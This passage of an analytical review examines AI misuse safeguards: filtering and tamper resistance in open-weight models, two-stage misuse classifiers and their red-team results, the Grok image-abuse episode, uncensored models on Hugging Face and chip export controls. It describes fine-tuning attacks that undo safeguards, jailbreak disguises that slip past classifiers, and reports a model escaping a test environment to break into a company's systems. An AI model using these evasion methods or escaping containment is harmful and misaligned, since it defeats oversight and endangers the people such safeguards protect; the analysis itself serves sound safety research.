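Rosati and colleagues also proved that a model's lack of knowledge at release does not guarantee that it will learn slowly afterward. In their simplest example, a model multiplies its input, which is always −1 or +1, by a single parameter a, and the right answer is the input itself. At a = 0 the output is always 0, so it contains no information about the right answer. The loss is ½(a − 1)², and its gradient at a = 0 is −1, so one fine-tuning step of size 1 changes a to 1 and makes every answer right.

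The proof is sound, but the experiment is weaker evidence against filtering. Rosati and colleagues drew their questions from the full set, including those O'Brien and colleagues had dropped because the answers could be guessed from the options alone. One of the three models used to find such questions got 55 percent of the full set right without seeing any questions, slightly more than the rewritten filtered model achieved after fine-tuning. The models may therefore have learned partly how to take the test. The experiment also compared a sped-up filtered model with an unfiltered model in its original form. An attacker might be able to speed up the unfiltered model too, in which case filtering could still make a difference.

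Rosati and colleagues suggested that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance once one allows for rewriting, but they also described their result as a limit on certification, not on the usefulness of filtering. Their evidence fits the second, weaker conclusion better.

### Training against the removed material

Filtering leaves a model without knowledge of a subject but does nothing to make the subject harder to learn. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to do both, with medicine standing in for dangerous knowledge. They ranked educational web pages by medical content and removed the most medical ones until they had taken out 20 percent of the text. They then used the most medical part of what they had removed, equal to 5 percent of the original text, as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps came one step with the sign reversed:

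new parameters = old parameters + step size × gradient of the loss on medical text

The reversed training step makes the model worse at predicting medical text. Such steps tend to damage a model's general ability when developers apply them after pretraining. In DETER, ordinary training continued between the reversed steps, and at the largest model size, the loss on general text ended only 0.01 above that of an unfiltered model. Performance on biology fell more because biology overlaps with medicine.

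Glarou and Jaggi then fine-tuned each model on medical papers and counted the training tokens it needed before it could predict other medical papers as accurately as an unfiltered model of the same size.

| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with reversed steps | Last column relative to filtering alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.39 million | 3 times |
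| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million | 4 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million | 14 times |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million | 20 times |

The advantage of the reversed steps grew with model size, while RMU added little at any size. This supports suppressing knowledge while a model is forming rather than afterward. But filtering alone forced an attacker to supply only about one book's worth of text, and the reversed steps raised this to about twenty books, still only 0.01 percent of what the model had processed in pretraining. Every model caught up with its unfiltered counterpart.

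### Filtered protein models

Maiwald and colleagues studied models that predict sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, instead of words. Scientists use these models to design and analyze proteins, and developers usually release them with open weights. Filtering training data is already the preferred safeguard in this field. For example, the developers of ESM3-open left out many viral proteins.

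The researchers trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering mainly affected predictions about viral proteins, and its effect increased with model size. One test compared the models' predictions of the effects of mutations with laboratory results. Larger unfiltered models made better predictions for both viral and other proteins. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the filtered models improved just as much as the unfiltered ones on other proteins but only 36 percent as much on viral proteins.

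Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance. The computing for the largest model cost $47 to $79. Smaller models cost much less, so cost might become a real obstacle at much larger sizes, but nobody has tested that. The estimate leaves out the work of finding the sequences, which Maiwald and colleagues considered reasonable because most of the relevant data is public. The obstacle that O'Brien and colleagues hoped would slow attackers is therefore largely missing for protein models.

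Models trained without data on a particular family of viruses generally did not learn to predict that family's proteins from data on other families. Maiwald and colleagues found this encouraging because it means that restricting access to the most sensitive data could keep both the original developer and later users from building the capability. The restriction would be a passive safeguard that no one could remove by editing a model, but it would come too late for data that people have already copied.

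### Why the results differ

In Deep Ignorance, filtering resisted fine-tuning on hundreds of millions of tokens, while in DETER, 100,000 tokens were enough to overcome it. The figures are hard to compare because the studies measured recovery differently.

| Study | What the filter removed | Fine-tuning material | Measure of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Weapons-related biology | Scientific papers | Answers to factual questions |
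| Rosati and colleagues | The same, in the same models | Questions from the benchmark | Answers to similar questions |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine | Medical papers | Prediction of other medical papers |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | The removed sequences | Predictions about viral proteins |

A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, which takes far less text than learning the facts in them. This probably explains much of the difference between DETER and Deep Ignorance, though the models in DETER were also smaller. Fine-tuning on test questions, as Rosati and colleagues did, may also raise scores partly by teaching the format of the test. A misuser would need usable knowledge. The factual questions in Deep Ignorance come closest to testing for that, but answering them is still very different from carrying out a real project.

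The effect of model size also differed between the studies. In DETER, the number of tokens needed to overcome filtering alone stayed about the same or fell slightly as models grew, but for the protein models it rose. This may be partly because Glarou and Jaggi gave larger models more pretraining data, whereas Maiwald and colleagues gave every size the same amount. Neither result can be safely extrapolated to models hundreds of times larger.

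### Limits of the laboratory evidence

A filtered model can still use dangerous knowledge that someone supplies in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant summary with each question. Adding circuit breaking stopped them from doing so, because it interferes with how a model processes such text, wherever the text comes from. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the summary.

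This weakness matters less than it may seem to because, as O'Brien and colleagues pointed out, a misuser who can find the right passage could also read it without the model's help. The model helps more if it can connect many passages or explain them to a novice, but multiple-choice questions hardly test those abilities. The same property can be an advantage in a hosted model, since the company could withhold a subject from the model and supply the missing documents only to users it has vetted.

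The models were also weak. O'Brien and colleagues stopped adding training once their unfiltered model passed 50 percent on the full WMDP-Bio test. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a widely used open-weight model of similar size, scored 72 percent. A more capable model might infer some of the missing knowledge from related subjects that the filter left in. There is little evidence from larger models, and some of it is unfavorable. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites a study by Wallace and colleagues that found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, though differences in how developers filter make such results hard to compare.

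None of these studies measured harm, or even whether a person could do more with an unprotected model than with a protected one. In Clymer and colleagues' formal model, a safeguard's value depends on how much time it adds to a misuser's project. O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning attacks took about 17 hours of computing, which would hardly delay a project that lasts months. Finding the right text and learning how to fine-tune could delay a novice much longer, but the experiments did not measure that time because the researchers already had the data and the skills.

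Failed attacks are also weaker evidence than successful ones, which prove that a safeguard can be undone. After a failed attack, a better method may still exist, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged about their own tests.

### A release that cannot be reversed

*Open Technical Problems* uses two OpenAI models to illustrate that an open-weight release is permanent. In April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, which it hosted itself. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have reversed a release of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in this way, as people were downloading it more than 3 million times a month.

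The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the Chinese developer Z.AI wrote with the AI safety organization Concordia AI, calls open-weight releases one-directional. A company cannot make a model private again after publishing it, and a corrected version protects people only if downstream developers choose to install it. A safeguard that was passive at release therefore depends on the behavior of many downstream developers once it needs repair.

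The need to repair a safeguard can emerge late, as it did with the Deep Ignorance models. O'Brien and colleagues published their results on the models in August 2025, and Rosati and colleagues described the effect of rewriting the parameters fourteen months later. The delay did no harm because the models were too weak to be dangerous. If they had been able to help someone build a weapon, the problem would have affected every copy already in circulation.

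Permanence also affects how to interpret the cost of tampering. A car thief has to get past the immobilizer in each car, but one skilled person can remove a model's safeguards and share the result, including through platforms that distribute altered models. If removing a safeguard costs $200,000 and 1,000 people use the altered copy, the cost is $200 per user, and only the first user needs expertise. The amount of fine-tuning a safeguard withstands is therefore a much better measure of the difficulty for the first misuser than for later ones.

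According to the framework, fine-tuning and running the largest open-weight models requires substantial computing power and expertise, so misuse of them is likely to be concentrated among well-resourced groups. Fewer people can therefore exploit an altered copy, but those who can may be the most capable of serious harm.

Developers can respond by testing a model against deliberate tampering before release and by leaving a wide margin of safety. They can also host the model and observe how people use it before publishing its parameters. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues concluded that society cannot rely on prevention alone once a model is public. This conclusion supports downstream defenses, regardless of which safeguards should come first.

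### Which safeguards resemble an air bag

Refusal training in a downloaded model is like a removable seat belt. It protects people from a casual user who leaves the model as it is, but a determined misuser can easily remove it. Unlearning aims to remove the dangerous knowledge itself, but the methods tested so far can also be undone easily. Researchers even undid circuit breaking by fine-tuning a model on ordinary encyclopedia text, which suggests that a safeguard can be lost without any attempt to remove it.

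Data filtering is closer to an air bag, because it has no switch for a misuser to turn off. It may be even closer to a small car engine, which the owner can replace only by finding a more powerful one and knowing how to install it. How well filtering protects others depends on how easy the removed data is to get. For the protein models it was freely available, but for weapons-related biology in language models it may take money and expertise to assemble. Reversed training steps make it harder to train a model on the removed data, though so far only in small models.

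The comparison also depends on the kind of misuse. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. Filtering made these models only slightly harder to fine-tune into answering harmful requests, and it made them easier to mislead with prompts full of bad examples. O'Brien and colleagues suggested that filtering can keep a model from learning precise facts, which it can learn only from particular documents, but cannot prevent general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with anything. Filtering is therefore more promising against weapons that require specialist knowledge than against fraud.

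All of these safeguards become more passive, like air bags, when a company keeps the model's parameters private. A customer cannot fine-tune away the refusals of a hosted model unless the company offers fine-tuning as a service. Filtering the training data then has a different use. If a disguised request gets past the refusals, the model still cannot provide facts it never learned.

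## Measurements from services that host and distribute models

A company that keeps a model on its own computers can also add controls outside the model. These range from written rules, which depend entirely on users' behavior, to classifiers that check every exchange. Measurements from live services show how these controls work on real users, which laboratory tests cannot do. But the measurements rarely include a comparison group, and often only the company has the data.

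### Usage policies

A usage policy gives a company grounds to act against customers who break it, but it does not block any requests.

Events on the social network X in early 2026 suggest that a rule alone can do little. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, has a public account on X. In late December 2025, large numbers of users began asking it to undress people in other users' photos. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European nonprofit AI Forensics, notes that xAI's terms made users responsible for what Grok produced. On 3 January, Musk warned that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Five days later, X restricted the tool itself.

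The warning may have deterred some people, but nobody measured how many. It also applied only to illegal content, and a fake picture of someone in a bikini is not illegal everywhere.

### Bans and misuse reports

A company can ban someone for misuse only after detecting it, and by then some of the harm may have happened. Banned users can also switch to other models. In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026), of Cisco's security research group Talos, wrote that after AI companies banned state-sponsored hackers, the hackers moved to models they ran themselves. He gave no figures, so it is unclear how many did this or how much the move slowed them down.

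AI companies publish reports about misuse they have found on their services. These reports can show that a kind of misuse occurs and how people went about it. For instance, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* refers to a revelation in September 2026 that people had used Anthropic's model Claude in ways that could support work on biological weapons. One such case is enough to show that some people attempt this kind of misuse and that the risk is more than a concern among researchers.

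The reports cannot show how common misuse is, because

detected cases = actual cases × share detected

and the company knows only the first of these numbers. Suppose a company bans 200 accounts in the first half of a year and 400 in the second. Misuse may have doubled. Or there may have been 1,000 misusers in both periods, with the company catching 20 percent of them at first and 40 percent later. A rising number of bans can therefore be bad news about misuse or good news about detection. A company that doesn't look for misuse will have none to report.

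A method biologists use to count wild animals could help estimate the number of misusers, including those the company missed. Suppose automatic monitoring identifies 60 misusers, tips from outsiders identify 40, and 20 people are on both lists. Monitoring caught half of the people named in the tips. If it also caught half of all misusers, there were about 120, of whom the company missed 40. The method requires the two lists to be independent, but careful misusers probably avoid both kinds of detection, so the true number would be higher than the estimate.

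### Identity checks and the defenders' complaint

Security analysts often need the same help from a model as attackers do, such as explaining how malicious software works or judging whether an attack on a known flaw would succeed. The text of a request may not show whether it came from an analyst or an attacker. Bianco calls the resulting refusals of analysts' requests a safety penalty. After each refusal, the analyst has to do the work by hand and loses time during an attack.

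Bianco's main example is from July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models. OpenAI had removed the model's safeguards for the test. Hugging Face tried to investigate the break-in with the hosted model it normally used, but that model refused. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and the switch delayed its response to the break-in. Bianco pointed out that few organizations have the expertise to make such a switch during an emergency.

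One reply to this complaint is verified access, in which the company checks who a customer is and what work they do, then relaxes its restrictions for that account. But a defender has to enroll before an emergency, and a small hospital without a security team may never do so. A criminal could also steal a verified account, so the company still has to monitor its use.

Verified access would not fully satisfy Bianco, who wants defenders to have the final say over what their AI will do. He recommended that defenders record how often their models refuse and keep another model ready. He also argued that attackers lose nothing to refusals because they can choose a model that doesn't refuse, but this is true only if that model is as good for their purpose. Bianco described the newest restricted models as more capable at cybersecurity, so attackers who cannot use them lose some capability, though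 he thought open-weight models had closed most of the gap in reasoning.

### A classifier on every exchange

Classifiers are the most automatic of these controls because they work without a complaint, an investigation or the user's cooperation. The most detailed published measurements come from Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

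An earlier Anthropic system had one classifier for requests and another for answers. Testers got past it by scattering a question through a long piece of computer code, which the model then put back together. They also had the model refer to chemicals by harmless names, such as food flavorings, so that the answer looked innocent when read without the question. Anthropic's researchers therefore built an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the request while the model is writing. This made such tricks harder but used 50 percent more computing than the earlier system.

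They reduced the compute needed by checking in two stages, much as airport staff send everyone through a metal detector and search only the people who set it off. A classifier that uses little compute checks every exchange. It can be overcautious because the exchanges it flags go to a better classifier instead of being refused.

In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the activations the model has already computed while writing its answer:

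harm score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

Here the a's are activations, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The probe averages its scores over neighboring tokens so that a single suspicious word does not trigger it. It needs very little computation. In an example based on Google's open-weight Gemma models, a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate model takes about 8 billion.

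The probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage, a separate language model trained as a classifier. The system combined the two scores, giving the probe 55 percent of the weight and the classifier 45 percent, and refused the exchange if the combined score was too high. The errors of the probe and the classifier were more independent than those of two separate classifiers, which makes the extra layer more useful. Their errors were probably more independent because the probe uses the model's internal activations while the classifier uses the text.

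Anthropic paid testers to look for ways to get eight dangerous questions answered. The researchers counted a serious failure when one method got answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Attempts | Serious failures | Failures per million attempts | Computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 100% | 0.073% |
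| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without the probe | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with the probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system. The only serious failure took 30 hours to find, and no method worked on all eight questions. The refusal rate comes from a trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025.

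The reduction in cost is much more certain than the improvement in security. At the oldest system's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would produce three to four serious failures on average, with about a 12 percent chance of one or none. The systems also protected different models, and the researchers changed the questions and payments between tests. Expert testers outside the payment program found methods that worked on every question against the two-stage system that lacked the probe, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

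Once a misuser has spent 30 hours finding a method of getting past a safeguard, that method may work again immediately, so the failure rate per attempt is not the chance that their next request will succeed. For a novice, the time needed to find a method is a better measure of protection, as in Clymer and colleagues' model of misuse.

A classifier can reduce harm even when someone gets past it, because disguising a request often makes the answer worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two disguises on a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74 percent correctly without a disguise, 49 percent with one disguise, and 32 percent with the other. The large difference between the two suggests that a misuser could find a disguise that lowers accuracy less.

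### When misuse is rare

A refusal rate of 0.05 percent is one exchange in 2,000, which seems negligible. But if misuse is rarer still, most of the people a classifier blocks will be innocent:

share of blocks that are correct = ms / (ms + (1 − m)f)

In the table, m is the share of exchanges that are misuse, s is the share of misuse the classifier catches, and f is the share of legitimate exchanges it blocks. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, with s = 99 percent and f = 0.05 percent. Nobody knows m, so the table uses three possible values.

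| Misuse | Misuse blocked per day | Legitimate exchanges blocked per day | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 990 | about 5,000 | 17% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99 | about 5,000 | 2% |
| 1 in 1 million | about 10 | about 5,000 | 0.2% |

In the last row, the classifier catches nearly all misuse and allows 99.95 percent of legitimate exchanges, yet it blocks about 500 legitimate exchanges for each harmful one. This may be acceptable if a block leaves a student with one unanswered question and the alternative is help with a biological weapon. Banning every blocked user or reporting them to the police would be unacceptable. The more severe the response, the more evidence the company needs, such as a pattern of requests or a review by a person.

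False positives also affect some users more than others. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A biology teacher may therefore be blocked repeatedly while most customers never notice the safeguard, so an average over all traffic understates the burden on people whose work is closest to the dangerous subject.

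### Holding a model back

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse a model for cyberattacks or biological weapons depends on what safeguards its developers build and how they test them. Eadicicco (2026) described the aim in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* as ensuring that safety and security measures keep pace with development. AppleInsider's *Anthropic pauses advanced AI model release to enhance safety & security* (2026) also gives preventing misuse as a reason.

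Withholding a model prevents the public from misusing it, however skilled the misuser is. But it also denies the model to every legitimate user the company has not chosen, while a classifier might refuse only one exchange in 2,000. Anthropic gives up sales by waiting, so its decision is better evidence that it doubts its own filters than a statement alone would be. The decision does not show that the classifiers in the January paper failed, because they covered only a few kinds of weapon and protected older models.

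The pause is voluntary and does not bind any other company. Amodei proposed laws that would require risk assessments, testing and audits across the industry. He also argued that good practices spread without laws, because companies copy whatever helps a competitor attract staff and customers.

### Image editing with Grok

Outsiders can rarely count misuse of a chatbot because conversations are private. Grok was an exception in early 2026. Its account on X publicly posted the images it generated, so researchers could measure misuse as X changed its safeguards.

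Interest rose sharply on 31 December 2025, when Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. They estimated that at least 41 percent of the 4.4 million, or 1.8 million, were sexualized images of women.

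The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 images and classed about 65 percent as sexualized. The sample included 101 sexualized images of children, which implies about 23,000 such images in total. The group counted men and children as well as women, which explains part of the difference between the estimates.

AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests were enough to make these images, so users did not have to get around any safeguard. It also found that 95 percent of the posts mentioning Grok in its sample were replies to someone else's post. A person could find a stranger's photo and have it altered without leaving the page.

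X introduced its first restriction on 8 January, when it limited image generation by Grok's account to paying subscribers. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) notes that the separate Grok app still let people generate images without paying. On 14 January, X announced that it had also blocked the account from editing images of real people in revealing clothing for all users, including subscribers.

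| Dates | Restriction on X | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| 22–30 December | None | 311,762 images posted |
| 31 December–8 January | None until the last day | More than 4.4 million images posted |
| 25 December–1 January | None | 53% of sampled images showed people in minimal attire |
| 13–14 January | Subscribers only; wider block announced on the 14th | Under 10% showed people in minimal attire |
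| 14–16 January | Both | The chatbot complied with 45 of 55 test requests |
| 27–28 January | Both | The chatbot complied with 29 of 43 test requests |

Conger and colleagues reported that the first restriction significantly reduced the number of images. AI Forensics found that verified users made 22 percent of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterward. If these users kept making as many images as before, the total fell by 78 percent. The share of images showing people in minimal attire also fell, from 53 percent to less than 10, so the number of such images would have fallen by about 96 percent. This estimate is rough because some people may have subscribed to keep using the tool, and interest may already have been fading.

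The fall in the share is hard to attribute to the wider block, because most of the fall had happened by the time X announced the block. X may have introduced filters before announcing them. Subscribers may also have asked for different things, perhaps because an account linked to a payment is less anonymous.

The wider block was incomplete. Matthews (2026) reported in The Washington Times that free users could still edit images on X the next day by clicking a picture and choosing the edit button. Conger and colleagues found that Grok's account then mostly did not respond to requests for bikini images but still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits.

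The measurements in the last two rows come from nine Reuters reporters, who gave Grok clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked for sexualized or humiliating versions. According to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent*, they often told Grok that the person pictured had not agreed or was especially vulnerable. Grok complied with 82 percent of the requests in the first round and 67 percent in the second. With so few requests, the difference could be due to chance.

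The reporters tried the same or nearly the same requests on ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, which refused all of them. The technology to refuse evidently existed, so the difference lay in what each company chose to build and run. xAI's conduct also varied between its products. AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations with Grok outside X and found that most contained nudity or sexual activity and were far more explicit than the public images. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that such material on Grok's website disappeared only after journalists asked about it.

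### The EU ban on nudification apps

The European Union has since put the duty on the companies, with a ban that took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The law, as quoted by Jarovsky in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), covers AI systems that create realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material. Companies can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

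*EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that the ban prohibits providers from offering such a system in the EU unless it has adequate technical safeguards, such as ways of detecting abuse. This resembles requiring carmakers to fit air bags, because a company can no longer meet its duty by telling users to behave.

The ban applies to AI systems, so it should cover Grok's website and app. AI Forensics had complained that the EU's law on online platforms did not cover them. But the ban's wording may exclude many of the bikini images that caused the outcry in January, because a bikini covers the intimate parts and standing in one is not a sexual activity. AI Forensics had warned that laws limited to sexually explicit images miss much of this harm. The ban also forbids using such systems, but a person who runs an open-weight model at home can ignore that rule as easily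 as any usage policy.

### Models without safeguards on Hugging Face

People download many of Hugging Face's models and run them on their own machines, so the company's main control over misuse is deciding which models to offer.

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported for the news site Transformer that more than 6,500 models on the platform in July had tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", which mean that someone has removed the safeguards. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, counted 3,273,389 public model repositories there in November, so the tagged models make up about 0.2 percent. This share is a poor measure of the danger, since thousands of people can use one capable model. The count of tagged models also leaves out untagged models without safeguards, and it may include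 many that are too weak to do much harm.

Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorized access or generate malicious code. A model without safeguards may be able to do all of these things even if it wasn't designed to. In early October, the company took down a model whose name advertised it for offensive cyberattacks, but other models by the same creator stayed up, as did models that other people openly promoted for attacks. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed that model and not the others.

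A rule based on a model's purpose depends heavily on how the creator describes the model. Someone who deletes the word "offensive" from the model's name can offer the same parameters with less risk of removal. A rule based on what the model does in tests would be harder to evade, but Hugging Face would have to run the tests and decide which abilities to forbid.

There are reasons to be cautious about a complete ban. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed a tool for removing safeguards, said that it merely makes a model answer questions. Security defenders who are tired of refusals may want that. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but thought that offering models without them to everyone created obvious risks. His argument is strongest for people who lack the skill or patience to alter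 a model.

Hugging Face can act quickly in other cases. Düzgün's scan found five repositories with malicious files, which people had downloaded 2,428 times. Two contained a program that gives an attacker control of a Windows computer, and the other three tried to make AI agents download and run harmful code. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* that Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November, two days after Düzgün published the findings.

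At least four of the five had "abliterated" or "uncensored" in their names, so the attackers seem to have targeted people looking for models without safeguards. Hugging Face protected these people from hidden malware but continued to distribute models that might help them attack others. Removing malware is easier to justify, because malware has no legitimate use for the person who downloads it. Even so, Cornelißen found one of the files still available from Ollama, another distributor.

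Models can also move between distributors in the other direction. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes image models that users uploaded to Hugging Face after another platform, Civitai, banned the models. Civitai acted under pressure from payment processors, which do not handle AI models but could influence a platform that relied on them to get paid.

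### How far open-weight alternatives weaken hosted safeguards

The Grok case suggests that hosted safeguards can prevent a great deal of misuse even when alternatives exist. People could already make sexualized images with open-weight models and specialized websites. Yet Fortune (2026) reported an estimate by the researcher Genevieve Oh that Grok was producing about 6,700 sexualized images an hour, while the five other leading websites averaged 79. Even if each of the five produced 79, Grok produced about 17 times as many as all of them together. Most of its users had evidently not been making such images elsewhere at nearly this rate. Much of the misuse happened because the tool was easy to use, free and on a popular site, so a safeguard in Grok from the beginning could have prevented it.

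No one appears to have measured how many of Grok's users turned to other tools after the restrictions. People can do so without technical skill if someone else will help them, and one person with an open-weight model can supply many people who would never install it. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) describes how users of the forum 4chan post requests for sexual images of real people, which other users fulfill. Such requests rose after a major deepfake site closed in 2025, though the statistical evidence is weak. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), another study of 4chan, says that open-weight image and video generators such as Stable Diffusion and Wan have made the threat worse.

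For cyberattacks, the value of a hosted safeguard depends more on how capable the alternatives are. Stokel-Walker cited tests by Anthropic in which the open-weight model GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on known browser flaws in 12 percent of attempts. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request once researchers had removed its safeguards. An attacker who needs only this level of help loses little when a hosted service refuses, but one who needs a more capable model must get past the host's classifiers, steal access or wait for open-weight models to improve. Estimates of that wait range from a few months to a year.

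## Case reports and engineering studies of controls on computing power

Access to training chips partly determines how long attackers must wait for better open-weight models. The United States has tried for years to keep advanced AI chips from some foreign buyers, mainly for military reasons. These controls are passive for potential victims, but most work only if companies declare their business honestly and check their customers carefully.

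### Why chips are a possible control point

Few companies can make the chips that advanced AI needs. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces nearly all of the most advanced ones. Chips are also physical objects that sellers have to ship and inspectors can count, whereas a model is a file that anyone who has it can copy.

Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, often for months. Each answer from the finished model takes far less computing, and a small model can run on a laptop. A limit on large quantities of chips therefore restricts who can train an advanced model, or serve one to millions of people, much more than it restricts who can use an existing model.

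### Export licenses and cloud customer checks

A company that wants to send advanced chips to certain countries needs a license from the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department. The exporter declares who will receive the chips and what they are for, and the bureau decides whether to allow the sale. The bureau has expanded these controls in steps since October 2022, but has also loosened some. According to the Compute Law Blog, it has reviewed direct exports of some less powerful chips to China case by case since January 2026, while still refusing most others.

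For years, Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad that they could not buy. Introl's *Remote Access Security Act* gives two examples. INF Tech rented 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through an Indonesian data center, and Tencent secured contracts worth $1.2 billion for 15,000 Blackwell chips through a Japanese provider. In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill that would treat some remote access as an export.

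The bureau then closed much of this gap itself with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a large volume of computing to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A data center that later takes on such customers also needs a license. The rule also requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on, but it exempts US-based companies that meet reporting requirements.

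Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, puts the threshold for a large volume at 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. The most powerful chips eligible for case-by-case review score just under 21,000, so about 570 of them would reach the threshold. INF Tech's rental was more than four times as large.

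Data centers that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a license. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the chip research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or canceled after the rule. This suggests that providers take the rule seriously, but their customers may have found computing power elsewhere.

Cloud providers therefore have to investigate who ultimately owns a customer. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) had already described data centers in February as on the front lines of national security law. But these checks filter out misuse poorly, because they concern where a customer's parent company is based and how much computing the customer rents. A fraud ring that set up a company in Florida and rented eight chips would not need a license.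 AI services' identity checks on their users are better suited to catching it.

### What the smuggling cases reveal

In November 2026 the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026) counted 17 defendants in six investigations into the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of chips. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes some of the methods. In Tampa, the supposed buyer was a real-estate firm that had never completed a property deal. Prosecutors allege that a Houston warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with labels for a brand that did not exist.

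The largest case concerns servers from the US company Super Micro. In August 2025 the company's compliance team counted 2,107 servers, but prosecutors allege that the team saw nonworking dummies and that the real machines were already in China. According to the indictment, a recording from that December shows a broker and others using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers from one machine to another the day before a government inspection. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that the broker later pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls.

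The table also draws on Constantin's *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026) and the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026).

| Case | Alleged quantity | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers | $2.5 billion | One guilty plea; a company co-founder denies the charges |
| Owner of a California technology company | More than $300 million | Arrested on 1 October |
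| Nine people in Taiwan | 74 of 130 servers reached China | Indicted in August |
| Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company | No official figure | Under investigation; no public charges |

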